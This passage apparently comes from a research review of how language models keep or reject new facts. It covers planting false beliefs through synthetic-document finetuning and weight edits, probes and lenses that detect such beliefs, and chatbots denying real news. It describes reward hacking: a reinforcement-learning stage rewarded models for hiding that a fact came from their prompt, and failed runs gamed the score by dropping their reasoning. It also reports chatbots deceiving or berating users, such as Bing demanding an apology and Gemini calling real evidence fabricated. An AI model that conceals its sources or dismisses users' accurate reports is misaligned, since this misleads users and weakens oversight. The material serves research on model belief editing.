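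Slocum and colleagues did find another trace of the training. When asked whether they held any surprising or unconventional beliefs, SDF models often named the planted fact. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages did, and the models had apparently learned to associate the fact with surprise. CODE's articles use similar language. The one about ABBA has the headline "Lost Tapes Rewrite Rock History" and calls the find a landmark discovery. A model trained on it might defend the new answer consistently and still name it when asked which of its beliefs are unusual.

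## Where the old and new answers meet inside the model

A model that names Australia every time could still contain everything it once learned about England. Researchers can't tell from its responses, which show only the tokens it selected. But if the model is open, they can record the numbers it computes to produce each token, and change some of them to see whether the answer changes. This gives evidence on whether a fact is stored in one place in the network, and whether a model that defends a new fact still represents it as false.

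### Reading a prediction before it is finished

For each token of its input, a language model maintains a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream. In LLaMA3-8B, the vector has 4,096 numbers, and each of the model's 32 layers reads it and adds its output to it. As Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the vector at first encodes little more than the identity of its token. By the last layer, the vector for the final token contains the model's prediction of the next token. Multiplying this vector by a fixed unembedding matrix, W_U, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

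Each layer has a feed-forward part and an attention part. The feed-forward part, which ROME and MEMIT edit, processes each token's vector separately. The attention part moves information between tokens through attention heads, each of which selects some earlier tokens and copies information from their vectors into the current token's vector. For example, when the model reaches "is" in "The President of the United States is", a head can copy information that earlier layers have computed about the United States.

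The logit lens is a way of reading a vector x from the middle of this process as words. It applies the final step early:

P(t | x) = softmax(W_U x)

Here t is a possible next token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If a vector from layer 20 gives "Biden" a high probability, the model's prediction already favors "Biden" at that layer. This estimate is rough because W_U fits the last layer, and earlier layers may encode the same information differently.

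### Tracing the return of the old answer

In the tests described earlier, Xie and colleagues found that mentioning the old answer before a question can undo an edit. To see how, they ran each edited model twice. The first run used a plain prompt, such as "The President of the United States is", which the edited model completes with "Trump". The second run put text about the old answer, Biden, before the same prompt. They then repeated the plain run but replaced one token's vector at one layer with that token's vector from the second run. If the prediction changed, the difference between the two vectors affected the answer.

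They made these swaps at two tokens. Swapping at the last token of the subject's name ("States" in this example) had its effect in the early layers, where it made the new answer less probable. Swapping at the last token of the prompt had its effect in the later layers, where it made the old answer more probable than the new one.

Some of the effect at the last token is automatic, because the prediction depends entirely on that token's vector at the last layer. Replacing the vector there must reproduce the answer from the second run. The experiment is informative because it shows the depth at which the old answer takes over.

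Xie and colleagues used the logit lens to examine the early effect. With the added text, the new answer was harder to read from the subject's vector, for example in layers 5 to 15. But the old answer still ranked below the new one there, so the added text weakened the new answer without replacing it with the old one. A likely reason, which Xie and colleagues didn't test, is that text before the subject's name alters the vector for which ROME and MEMIT computed their changes, so the edited weights may respond less strongly.

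To study the late effect, they compared the old answer's probability at the input and output of each part of a layer. The feed-forward parts lowered it, while some late attention parts raised it sharply. When they set the output of those attention parts to zero and repeated the swap at the last token, the old answer no longer overtook the new one.

The two answers therefore meet at the last token of the prompt. The new answer is already weaker when it reaches that token, and attention heads in the later layers add the old one.

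### Switching off the heads

To find out how much individual heads contribute, Xie and colleagues selected those whose output gave the old answer a probability above 0.1 through the logit lens. They set these heads to zero while the model processed the prompts that mention the old answer. These are the average probabilities of the two answers:

| Model and editing method | Old answer, heads on | Old answer, heads off | New answer, heads on | New answer, heads off |
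|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, ROME | 57.2% | 35.6% | 16.5% | 20.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B, MEMIT | 56.9% | 37.4% | 15.7% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ROME | 57.8% | 36.5% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | 57.5% | 32.4% | 12.2% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ROME | 55.7% | 40.0% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MEMIT | 55.0% | 37.3% | 13.8% | 22.2% |

The heads clearly help to bring back the old answer, but it remained more probable than the new one in every row. With ROME on LLaMA, the old answer lost 21.6 percentage points and the new answer gained only 4.2. The other 17 points went to other words. If the edit had left a strong new answer that the heads were only suppressing, that answer should have recovered much more. The result fits the early finding better, since a new answer that is already weak when it reaches the last token can't gain much when the old one is removed.

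The threshold of 0.1 also leaves out heads that each contribute a little, and these may add up. Setting a head to zero also removes everything else it does, which could spread probability over unrelated words. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen late heads would show how much of the change comes from general disruption, but Xie and colleagues report no such test.

They also tried a more precise cut, using singular value decomposition to split each head's output matrix into separate directions and removing only those that contributed most to the old answer. With ROME on LLaMA, removing the top tenth of directions lowered the old answer from 61.4% to 48.6% and raised the new one from 16.1% to 22.7%. The old answer fell less than when whole heads were turned off, but the new answer gained slightly more, perhaps because the narrower cut did less damage.

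It is less certain where the heads get the old answer. Xie and colleagues attribute that answer to the model's original knowledge. But all three kinds of added text are about the old answer, and one just repeats its name. Attention heads can copy words from earlier in a prompt, so a head that produces "Biden" might be copying the added text instead of retrieving something the model learned in pretraining.

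A second experiment gives some support to retrieval. Xie and colleagues trained a smaller Llama model to stop answering questions on chosen topics, then used an automated search to find text strings that made it answer again. Late attention heads were active here too, and removing the top tenth of directions cut the probability of the original answer from 54.0% to 29.0%. Nobody wrote the strings to name the answer, but the search could have put hints in them, and the experiment covered only 50 cases. The Wikipedia passages that Ma and colleagues used would make a better test, because they brought back old answers even when the answer itself was removed from the text.

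When a model refutes itself by writing "However, cricket is associated with England", copying could make every later mention of England more likely. Copying can't explain the first mention unless the prompt has already named England, as the two-answer probes do. If the prompt is a direct question about cricket that doesn't name England, the first mention has to come from the weights.

If the attention heads do retrieve the old answer, this is evidence against the idea that a model stores a fact in one place. ROME changes feed-forward weights, so an old answer that survives the edit must come from somewhere else or reach the prediction by another route.

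### Whether a planted fact looks true

A linear probe, like the one Yang and Jia used, can test whether a model represents a statement as true. It labels the statement true or false based on a weighted sum of the model's activations. Slocum and colleagues trained such probes on layer 35 of the edited Llama 70B models, using 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They then applied the probes to the planted facts. A planted fact passed only if the probe labelled the new answer true and the old answer false.

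Most facts taught by SDF passed this test, but the most egregious ones did not. So the training had usually changed how the model represented both answers, which is more than it needed to do to change the first word of a response. But facts that researchers only put in the prompt also mostly passed, and models often abandoned those facts when challenged. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep asserting a fact when challenged.

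The stricter probes tested for any consistent difference between planted falsehoods and truths. Slocum and colleagues taught a single Llama 3.1 8B model 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts they had not trained it on. They trained a probe on correctly labeled statements about 59 of these 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact. A probe that succeeds has found a pattern in the activations that separates false from true even on an unfamiliar topic.

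These probes identified most of the planted false facts, but missed all of those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events shortly before it. The misses after the cutoff are unsurprising, because the model had no knowledge of what really happened. The three earlier misses are more surprising, since the model's training data probably included reports of the real events. Slocum and colleagues conclude that no linear feature reliably separates these false facts from genuine knowledge, but they showed only that probes trained on 59 topics at one layer didn't find one.

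A probe's success doesn't show that the model disbelieves the fact either. A person can believe something while remembering that they learned it last week from a single newspaper. A planted fact can carry similar traces of its origin. Synthetic documents use different vocabulary from ordinary web pages, so the activations may reflect the style of the training text.

The 20 true facts controlled for this, because the model had also learned them from synthetic documents. When Slocum and colleagues left them out of the probe's training, the probe identified more of the false facts about events before the cutoff, presumably because it had begun to use signs that a fact came from synthetic documents, which don't indicate whether the fact is true.

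Even with the control, the probe used some unexpected information. Slocum and colleagues analysed one probe with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler features. Besides features for truth and falsehood, the probe relied on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios and features that respond to how normal a text is. The reliance on normality fits the finding that synthetic documents often express surprise, but a model can treat a fact as surprising and still accept it.

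The features for hypothetical scenarios are harder to dismiss, because a model that represents a planted fact somewhat like a hypothetical could later call it fictional, as Qwen3 did with Harry Kendall Thaw's marriage. To test this, researchers would have to change these features and count the denials. Yang and Jia ran this kind of test with their shifts towards "right" and "wrong". Slocum and colleagues only read the activations of their planted facts, so their probes don't show which differences affect what the model writes.

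### Words for falsehood

The Jacobian lens reads activations as words, like the logit lens, but first corrects for differences between layers. Gurnee and colleagues built it by measuring what happens to the final vector when the vector at an earlier layer changes slightly. For layer ℓ, they averaged this effect over many positions and about a thousand texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

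The vector h_ℓ comes from layer ℓ, h_final comes from the last layer at the same token or a later one, and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The words at the top of the resulting list are those that the vector makes the model more likely to write, now or later, averaged over many contexts. The lens can therefore detect a concept that the model never writes in its response.

Sutradhar and Roger, in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used this lens to look for signs that Qwen3-8B recognised a false statement. They placed a statement in the system prompt and decoded the activations just after it. At each layer, they counted how many of the ten highest-ranked tokens were on a list of words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". The list had 15 English words and 35 Chinese ones, because this model's activations decode into both languages. They averaged the counts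 over layers 16 to 28.

| Model and statement | Falsity words among the top ten |
|---|---|
| Original model, true fact | 0.007 |
| Original model, false fact | 0.534 |
| SDF model, the false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF model, false facts taught to other SDF models | 0.324 |

The 0.534 figure is an average count, not a probability. For example, one falsity word at seven of the 13 layers and none at the other six would give 0.54.

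An SDF model's reading for its own planted fact is as low as the original model's reading for a true one. The SDF model still produces falsity words for facts taught to other models, so it hasn't lost all ability to recognise falsehoods. But its reading for those facts is 0.324, about 40% lower than the original model's 0.534. If the two sets of facts are comparable, training on one false fact also weakened the model's reaction to unrelated ones. That would fit the earlier result that SDF models became worse at telling real things from invented ones. Part of the fall to 0.006 may therefore come from a general loss of scepticism, though most of it is specific to the planted fact.

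A simple mismatch between lens and model is unlikely to explain these low readings. Sutradhar and Roger fitted the lens on the original model, using 24 short texts, and then applied it to fine-tuned models with different weights. If fine-tuning had changed how a model represents falsehood, the old lens might no longer decode it, and the reading would fall even though the model still treated the fact as false. But they got the same results when they fitted a new lens on each fine-tuned model.

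Even a refitted lens can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues found its readings noisy in roughly the first third of a model's layers. The English part of the word list includes "incorrect" and "bogus" but not "fictional" or "hypothetical", which are the words Qwen3 models produced when casting doubt on new facts. A model could therefore represent a planted fact as part of a story and still have a falsity reading near zero.

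The readings also don't consistently track behaviour. Sutradhar and Roger compared them with how often models kept 80 false facts after a user objected twice. The original model had the highest readings and kept the facts in 0.6% of conversations. Two models trained to believe facts placed in the prompt had low readings and kept the facts in 47% and 55% of conversations. Within the first of these trained models, the readings didn't predict which facts it would give up (a rank correlation of 0.03). The second, which had further training, more often gave up facts with higher readings (a correlation of −0.37 between the reading and keeping the fact). The comparison didn't include the SDF models, so nobody has shown that their readings predict whether they will deny a particular fact.

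### Detecting a contradiction before training

A model's activations can also reveal a conflict before anyone trains it on the new fact. For *In Praise of Stubbornness*, Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-2 small, an early language model, facts that were familiar, new or in conflict with what it had learned. Without updating the weights, they recorded the activations and the gradients, which give the direction and size of the change that training on the fact would make to each weight. They then trained standard classifiers to sort the facts into the three groups, using the average, spread and range of these numbers in each layer.

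The best classifier was right 94.7% of the time when the familiar facts came from the model's pretraining, and 99.5% of the time when the researchers had just taught them to the model. Guessing would be right about a third of the time.

The task was easier than these figures suggest. The new facts concerned invented people, such as a Sylvan Myrthil whose mother tongue is Sylvan, and the conflicting ones came from CounterFact, so a classifier could do quite well by recognising odd names and unlikely objects. The model's output probabilities also worked as features, which makes sense because a conflict roughly means that the model gives the new answer a low probability and another answer a high one. The result shows that the information needed to detect a contradiction is available before training begins and that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use it, but it doesn't show that the model has a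 mechanism for noticing contradictions.

Much of this signal probably disappears once training succeeds. The gradient shrinks as the model's probability for the new answer approaches 1, so a fact that was a contradiction at first would come to look like a familiar one. Clemente and colleagues found that gradients were especially informative about facts the model had just learned, most likely because those facts produced almost no gradient. A developer could use such a classifier to decide which updates need a fuller explanation in their training text, but it would be a poor way to check whether the old answer was gone.

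Contradicting learned facts also did far more damage than adding new ones. Clemente and colleagues first trained models on 2,000 facts. Adding 1,000 unrelated new facts by ordinary fine-tuning left GPT-2 small about 93% accurate on the original 2,000. When the researchers then contradicted facts that the model had recently learned, its accuracy on the original facts fell below 60%, even with only 10 to 100 contradictions. Training only the neurons that earlier training had rarely used didn't prevent this. Larger models of the same generation, with up to 6 billion weights, showed the same pattern.

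This is more evidence that the model doesn't store each fact in a separate record, since rewriting one record shouldn't disturb thousands of others. But newer methods may do less damage, since CODE left Qwen's MMLU score almost unchanged. Clemente and colleagues suggest that future models keep both answers along with their context, as people do when they remember that Pluto used to count as a planet.

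### A fact that never reaches the reasoning

According to Xie and colleagues, an old answer competes with the new one. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure with no old answer to compete. The models were trained on obscure facts from biomedical and academic databases, at most 6% of which they could state beforehand. After training, they could state nearly all of the facts but could rarely combine two. A model might learn that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3, yet fail to name a drug that targets genes expressed in the embryo.

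To see whether the missing fact was present somewhere inside the model, Dai and colleagues used a method they call self-patching. They copied the vector for the first thing named in the question, here "embryo", from one layer into another layer of the same model as it processed the same question. This makes the contents of one layer available at a different point in the computation without adding any outside information. They tried every pair of layers and counted a question as recovered if any pair produced the right answer.

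| Accuracy on biomedical questions | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Two-step questions, model unchanged | 7.8% | 11.4% | 12.4% |
| Two-step, with a vector from an unrelated question | 15.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% |
| Two-step, with written reasoning | 13.2% | 28.8% | 39.0% |
| Two-step, with self-patching | 44.0% | 54.2% | 50.4% |

Moving a vector from an early or late layer into a middle one worked best. Dai and colleagues infer that the middle layers combine facts, and that fine-tuning often leaves a new fact in layers where the circuits used for reasoning can't access it, even though the model can still state it.

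Dai and colleagues also repeated the scan during training. Before the model had memorised a fact, no move helped. Around the time it could state the fact, some moves began to produce the right answer to the two-step question, although the unchanged model still got it wrong. With more training, the range of useful moves grew, in some cases until the model could answer correctly without any move. In other cases, the range stopped growing before that point. They attribute this stall to the loss, which is nearly zero once the model can state the fact, so further training changes little else. The same argument explains why training on "Australia" can leave the next sentence unchanged.

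The self-patching scores overstate how much of the failure this explains. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, so each question had 1,296 chances to come out right, counting the unchanged model. The control with an unrelated vector allowed only 36 attempts, because the researchers put the vector back into the layer it came from. Some of the gap between 18.4% and 54.2% may come from the extra attempts. Written reasoning also came fairly close to self-patching on the 7-billion-weight model, without anyone choosing the best layers for each question.

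Better evidence comes from a training method that Dai and colleagues built on the diagnosis. They added a term to the usual loss that makes the vector halfway through the model resemble the one three-quarters of the way through:

L = −log p(answer | question) + λ ‖h_middle − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

The weight λ scales the added term, and training treats h_late as fixed, so only the earlier layers move towards it. The method doesn't require choosing layers at test time. Two-step accuracy rose in all 12 comparisons across four models, including from 9.6% to 18.7% on Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.2% to 15.7% on LLaMA-3.2-3B. Applying the same term to the tokens just before the name brought no gain, which suggests that the vector for the name itself matters.

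Still, the improved models failed on more than four questions in five. In a pilot, the researchers also made a later layer resemble an earlier one, which raised accuracy from 10.2% to about 15.9%. This fits their finding that early layers also contain usable information, but it makes it less clear that the method works by moving a fact from late layers to middle ones. The gap isn't permanent, since *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) found that models can learn to generalise from facts they first memorised by rote.

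These results suggest another explanation for some of the failures described earlier. When the model answered "Eric Adams" to the question about Grove Press, the new fact about Cassandra Vane may never have reached the step that needed it. In that case, the model would have produced the old answer without any competition from the new one. A wrong answer to a multi-hop question is therefore weak evidence that a model has rejected a new fact.

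A model explicitly denies the new fact, as in "However, it was actually England", only when that fact is weak and the model still has a source for the old one, so poor routing alone doesn't explain the denial. Xie and colleagues' results point to this combination, because switching off the heads that carried the old answer only slightly strengthened the new one.

Neither experiment examined a response where a model states the new answer and then retracts it. Xie and colleagues measured the next words after a prompt, and Dai and colleagues scored short answers. A researcher could stop an edited model after "Australia. However, cricket" and apply both methods. If moving the vector for "cricket" to another layer made the model continue with Australia, the new fact was present but at the wrong layer. The old answer was overriding the new one if switching off the late heads had that effect.

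## New facts given in the prompt or found by web search

When a new fact is given in the prompt, the weights don't change, so everything the model learned about the old answer is still there, whereas after an edit it is hard to tell how much of the old answer remains. The new fact can also influence the whole response, not just the answer. If the model still denies the fact, a faulty edit can't be the cause. Chatbots usually receive news from after their training through prompts and search results.

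### Prompted facts under challenge

To give prompting a good chance of working, Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts (text that a developer places before the conversation) for each false fact, designed to be as convincing as possible. They then used the prompt that did best when the model compared descriptions of the false world and the real one.

With these prompts, Llama 3.3 70B used the false facts in practical tasks, questions about consequences and rough estimates, much as the SDF models did. But its belief in them fell substantially when the researchers told it to distrust its training and answer from common sense, a warning that had barely affected the SDF models. It also often abandoned the facts in debates with Claude.

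Some of this drop may reflect obedience rather than a change of mind, because a prompted model that receives the warning has two conflicting instructions and may be following the second. Even so, if one sentence can make the model abandon the new fact, the true answer was available all along. The debates are better evidence because Claude argued against the facts instead of telling the model to ignore them, though chat models often give in to a persistent user. The researchers also chose each prompt for its success in a side-by-side comparison, and a prompt chosen for surviving objections might have withstood them better.

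### Training a model to believe its prompt

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger tried to make models believe prompted facts more firmly. SDF needs a new training run for every set of facts, which is expensive for researchers who want to simulate many situations. Sutradhar and Roger instead trained one model, Qwen3-8B, to believe whatever appears in a marked part of its prompt.

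Their method, prompt-conditioned SDF, uses the same kind of synthetic documents as ordinary SDF. Each training example begins with a marked section stating a fact, followed by a document that takes this fact for granted. The loss covers only the document. Since the fact changes from one set of documents to the next, the model can do well by learning to treat any marked text as known. The training also included ordinary instructions, some with an empty or irrelevant marked section, which taught the model to behave normally when it had no relevant fact to use.

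To test the habit, they put false facts that the model had never trained on in the marked section and asked simple questions about them. The belief rate is the share of responses that act on the fact without naming the prompt as its source in either the answer or the written reasoning. The original model's rate was 0.09. It rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts, then by about 0.1 for each tenfold increase in the number of facts, reaching 0.86 at 10,000. Adding documents about the same facts had much less effect. In a smaller trial with 40 facts, going from 100 to 500 documents per fact raised the rate from 0.28 to 0.32.

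The 0.86 is probably somewhat too high. The same generator wrote the training facts and the test facts, and belief was lower for facts from two public datasets, at about 0.6 after training on 4,000 facts compared with 0.76 for the generator's own. It is also not entirely clear what the published rates count. An appendix puts belief without citing the prompt at about 0.54 after 100 training facts, below the 0.65 in the main result, so the higher figures may include some responses that did cite it. In the trial with 40 training facts, the original model acted on false facts in 30% of responses, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%.

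The larger Qwen3.6-27B cited the prompt even more often. After the same kind of training, it acted on about 90% of the facts, but its belief rate without citations never exceeded 20%. It had mostly learned to follow the marked text and to state that it was following it.

The earlier figures for how often a model kept a false fact after two objections come from a three-turn test. The user asked whether the statement was accurate, objected that it contradicted reliable sources, and then claimed to have checked authoritative references and told the model to correct itself. The original model kept the false fact in 2 of 320 conversations (0.6%), the model trained with prompt-conditioned SDF alone in 47%, and the version with further training in 55%.

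A conversation counted as a success only if the model asserted the fact at the start and still asserted it after both objections. The 0.6% is a share of all conversations, including those in which the original model rejected the fact immediately, so it doesn't show how often the objections changed the model's answer. Although 47% is a large improvement, the trained model still failed in more than half of the conversations.

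Even when a model kept the new fact, the rest of its response was sometimes inconsistent with it. One prompt given to a trained version of another model, OLMo-2-7B, stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When the user pointed out that Apple's own history gives 1976, the model defended 1995 and attributed the confusion to a rebranding. In the same paragraph, it mentioned that Rob Janoff had designed the logo in 1977 "for the original Apple Computer", 18 years before the supposed founding. The response never denies the new fact, so it isn't a self-refutation, but the old history clearly still influences the text.

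### Why rewarding silence about the source weakens the test

The version that kept facts in 55% of conversations had an extra stage of reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight responses to each question, a judge scored them, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. When the marked section contained a relevant false fact, a response scored 1 if it treated the fact as true and never named the prompt as its source, and 0 otherwise. The judge also read the reasoning, so a response scored 0 if its reasoning included a phrase such as "the provided facts state that".

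A model can earn this reward either by treating the fact as something it knows or by still treating it as an instruction but no longer writing that it does. The judge is given the same text in both cases, so the reward strengthens both. The belief rate can't distinguish them either, because it measures almost the same thing as the reward.

Some failed runs produced high scores that did not reflect what the score should measure. At a higher learning rate, the model reached a perfect belief rate of 1.0 but almost stopped writing reasoning. An earlier reward gave some credit for indirect references to the prompt. The model then acted on the facts 95% of the time, but when asked direct questions about unfamiliar facts, it cited the prompt in 78% to 93% of those responses.

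A model that names its source may still believe the fact. Someone who begins "according to this morning's paper" may fully believe the report, and a chatbot that passes on news should say where it came from. The trained models cited the prompt especially often for events after their knowledge cutoff, when they had no other source. The measure counts these responses as failures even if the model would defend the fact.

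The 47% result avoids this problem because it comes from the model before the reward stage. The rise to 55% is small, but it is some evidence of a sturdier belief because the reward didn't directly cover objections over several turns. The Jacobian lens readings described earlier were another attempt to check something the reward didn't target.

### Never told, told and disbelieved, or trained and still denying

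A chatbot can deny a real event in three situations. In the first, the event came after its training data ended and no search result mentioned it, so the model had no information about it. In the second, the prompt or a search result reported the event, but the model rejected the report. In the third, which includes the cricket model, developers had trained the model to give the new answer, but it denied that answer anyway.

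A model that was never told about an event can't be blamed for not knowing. But it has no basis for a denial either, because events after the cutoff can't appear in its training data whether or not they happened. In terms of Bayes' rule, the strength of the missing record as evidence is

P(no record | it happened) / P(no record | it did not happen) = 1 / 1 = 1

which leaves the odds where they were. The model can reasonably say that an invasion would be surprising, or that it can't tell. It can't infer that no invasion took place from never having read about one.

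### ChatGPT and the capture of Nicolás Maduro

United States forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. A few hours later, Barrett (2026) asked several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader (*The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*). ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen". *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* (Marcus) recounts that ChatGPT then attributed the user's supposed confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Claude balked at first, but then searched the web and answered correctly. Gemini also searched and answered correctly.

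ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2024, so its only information about the capture came from the question. The question assumed the capture had happened, but people often ask questions with false premises, so one user's wording is weak evidence. ChatGPT's mistake was to treat not knowing about the capture as proof that it hadn't happened. Claude began with about as little knowledge of the event, but it found reports through search and accepted them. In neither case did the model's weights hold an old answer that conflicted with a new one.

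ChatGPT probably answered incorrectly the first time because it didn't search the web. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, repeated the question two days after the raid, and ChatGPT searched and answered correctly. Its developer, OpenAI, is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. Searching takes time and computing power, and companies use automatic systems to decide which questions need it. However, OpenAI could have changed its system in the meantime, and one response on each day is too few to show how often either answer would appear.

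Perplexity, a search service built on language models, also denied the capture. It wrote that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025", which correctly dated its information, but it also suggested that any reports of a capture came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. A company spokesman said the system had flagged the question as likely fraud, so it might have spent less computing power on it and used old data. If so, this model, too, answered without being given the new fact.

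A later case looks more like disbelief. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), a post on the personal blog *In That Howling Infinite*, reproduces an argument from April in which ChatGPT kept denying the capture while the user insisted on it. A user's repeated claim isn't the same as a news report, and one conversation on a blog is weak evidence, but it shows that the problem could still occur three months after the event.

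Chatbots don't always deny surprising news. In March 2026, Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the Iran war* asked the three chatbots about the reported death of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. All three accepted the reports but got some details wrong. The question gave the date and asked which sources confirmed the news, which amounted to an instruction to search. The question about Maduro did neither, and that difference may matter more than how surprising each event was.

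A search can also supply the wrong fact. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes an audit of six chatbots on current news. A BBC Hindi article said Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners, but one chatbot found an English-language page that said 10–12% and answered 10%. The chatbot was wrong because it accepted what the page said, so this error isn't a case of a model resisting a new fact.

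### Chatbots that dispute the date

The current date is a useful test of disbelief because a model can't learn it from training and has to get it from the prompt, a tool or the user. *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) describes an early failure from February 2023. In screenshots, a user asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot where the second *Avatar* film was showing, and Bing replied that the film was not out yet. It gave the date as 12 February 2023 and claimed that this was before the film's release date, 16 December 2022. It then said it was "very confident" that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone was faulty, and demanded an apology.

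Bing had given the correct date itself, so it must have received that information, which it then rejected. Of these chatbots, Bing came closest to the pattern of self-refutation, since it gave the new answer, rejected it and settled on an old one. But the rejection took more than one message, and the correct date came from outside the weights.

A similar dispute occurred with Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had access a day before the release, told the model that the year was 2025, and it denied it. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), he showed it news articles, images and search screenshots, which it said were fabricated. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model's pretraining data went only up to 2024 and that it was offline at first. Once it could search the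 web, it accepted the date and apologised.

Gemini had also been told the date and rejected it. Its reason had some merit, because a user can fake a screenshot more easily than the results of a search that the model runs itself. But people routinely use models after their training cutoff, so a date a year or so later should be among the easiest new facts for a model to accept.

Gemini 3 didn't always accept information from its own tools and instructions. In the LessWrong post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a user reports that the system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025, but Gemini treated that date as being in the future and the user's article about recent AI models as fiction. A plausible explanation is that text written before 2025 mentions dates in late 2025 mostly in forecasts and stories, so a prompt with such a date resembles the start of one.

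Three months later, the disbelief still appeared in the reasoning but rarely in the answers. Another LessWrong post, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, quotes Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning about who led the Department of War. The model had real search results from 2026 but wrote that they suggested "alternate reality or satire". It still correctly named Pete Hegseth. When asked about the vice president, it called the search results "almost certainly simulated" and planned to answer from them as if they described the present. The user found that it nearly always reached a reasonable answer.

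These responses are the reverse of the cricket example, because Gemini's doubt came first and it still gave the new answer. They also resemble those of the prompted models that Slocum and colleagues tested, which acted on a fact without firmly believing it. Gemini might express its doubt if a user asked it to check its answer, though the post doesn't report trying this.

### Telling a chatbot not to deny the news

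Developers can reduce such denials by putting recent facts in the system prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the Claude apps start every conversation with one, partly to supply up-to-date information. Developers who connect to Claude directly don't get this information, so the same model may deny an event in one product and confirm it in another.

In June 2026, after Claude Opus 5's training data ended, Anthropic suspended access to two other models because of export controls. Willison (2026) quotes a passage about the suspension from Opus 5's prompt. The passage describes what happened and how Claude responds if someone asks, including that it "doesn't deny the suspension happened". Anthropic evidently thought that supplying the fact might not be enough to prevent a denial. The prompt also links to the company's statement, which a doubtful user can check.

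Events that nobody listed in advance need a general rule. The prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tells Claude to neither confirm nor deny claims about events after June 2026 that it can't verify without a search. For questions about current officeholders, Claude should give its latest information, warn that it may be out of date, and suggest a web search. This is the right response for a model that was never told about an event, and ChatGPT's answer about Maduro would have broken the rule. But the rule is only an instruction in a prompt, and Anthropic's page gives no figures on how often Claude follows it.

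One case may come closer to a model denying something in its training data. The prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. Willison explains that the model would otherwise have denied this, because its knowledge ended too early and it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. That older fact would make a report of his presidency look like another false claim. If the model had seen a fair amount of text about the 2024 election and the inauguration, this was denial after training, with old knowledge overriding newer knowledge in the weights, as in the cricket example. If it had seen almost none, it just hadn't learned the new fact.

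Anthropic removed the sentence from the prompt for Claude 4.7, whose reliable knowledge extended to January 2026. Its training data presumably included a year of ordinary news in which Trump was president, with many independent reports of that fact and many of its consequences. Few of the edits in the experiments had nearly as much support.
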